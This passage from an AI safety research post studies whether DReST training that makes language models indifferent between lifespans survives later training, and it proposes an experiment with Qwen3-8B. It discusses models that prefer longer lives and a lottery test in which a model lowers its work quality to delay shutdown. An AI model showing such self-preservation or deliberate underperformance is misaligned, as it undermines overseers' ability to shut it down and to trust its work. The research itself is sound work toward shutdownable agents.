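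None of these experiments took a model with gaps and trained it further. *Utility Engineering* compares models of different sizes, which also differ in their data and training. It suggests that current methods tend to produce fairly complete preferences when nobody tries to prevent it, so developers shouldn't expect gaps to appear by themselves. It provides little evidence about whether deliberately created gaps would last.

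The DReST experiments offer more direct evidence about lifespans. Before DReST training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already chose fairly randomly between lifespans, with a neutrality of 0.709, so ordinary development doesn't remove all randomness from such choices. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the Llama-3.2-3B model trained with ordinary rewards always chose the long life, but it hadn't been through DReST first. Its result shows what choices ordinary rewards produce, but not how quickly they would undo an existing gap.

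The larger models became almost perfectly neutral after a single pass through the DReST prompts. This is encouraging for developers who want to create gaps, but a change that takes so little training might also be easy to reverse with further training.

### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could test this with the models and prompts they already have. They would first train Qwen3-8B with DReST and confirm that it has gaps, then make several copies and continue training each one differently:

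- on tasks that give it no control over its lifespan;
- on tasks where it can extend its life and ordinary rewards favour doing so;
- on the same tasks with the DReST discount attached;
- on the same tasks with ordinary rewards, plus occasional DReST prompts from the original training.

They should also give the first two kinds of training to a copy of the original Qwen3-8B, to see how the training affects a model without deliberate gaps.

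At regular intervals, they would run the step-by-step sweetening test proposed earlier. The table gives idealised chances that the model chooses the long life, which always scores 8, as the short life's score varies.

| Short life's score | Gap with even odds | Gap with uneven odds | Ranks lives by score | Always prefers long lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
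| 10 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Neutrality scores alone could be misleading, because the model with uneven odds has less entropy than the one with even odds but still has a preferential gap. The researchers would also have to improve the long life while keeping the short one fixed, using tasks the model hadn't seen in training. Reading the probabilities directly from the model, as Cullen and colleagues did, would reveal small changes before they affected many of its answers.

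The model should also repeat the lottery test, in which it can lower the quality of its work to raise the chance that shutdown comes later. It might still choose randomly between guaranteed lifespans after it had become willing to do worse work for better odds of a long one. That willingness matters more for shutdown than whether the model still chooses randomly between guaranteed lifespans.

If the gaps closed only when ordinary rewards favoured longer lives, developers would know which tasks needed the discount. If they closed even when the later tasks gave the model no control over its lifespan, developers would have to use DReST throughout training or at the end, and any later update could close the gaps. If they stayed open in every copy, that would be good evidence against the worry about gradient descent, at least for small models that choose from a written list. The experiment would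 then need repeating with agents that must work out for themselves which actions prolong their lives.
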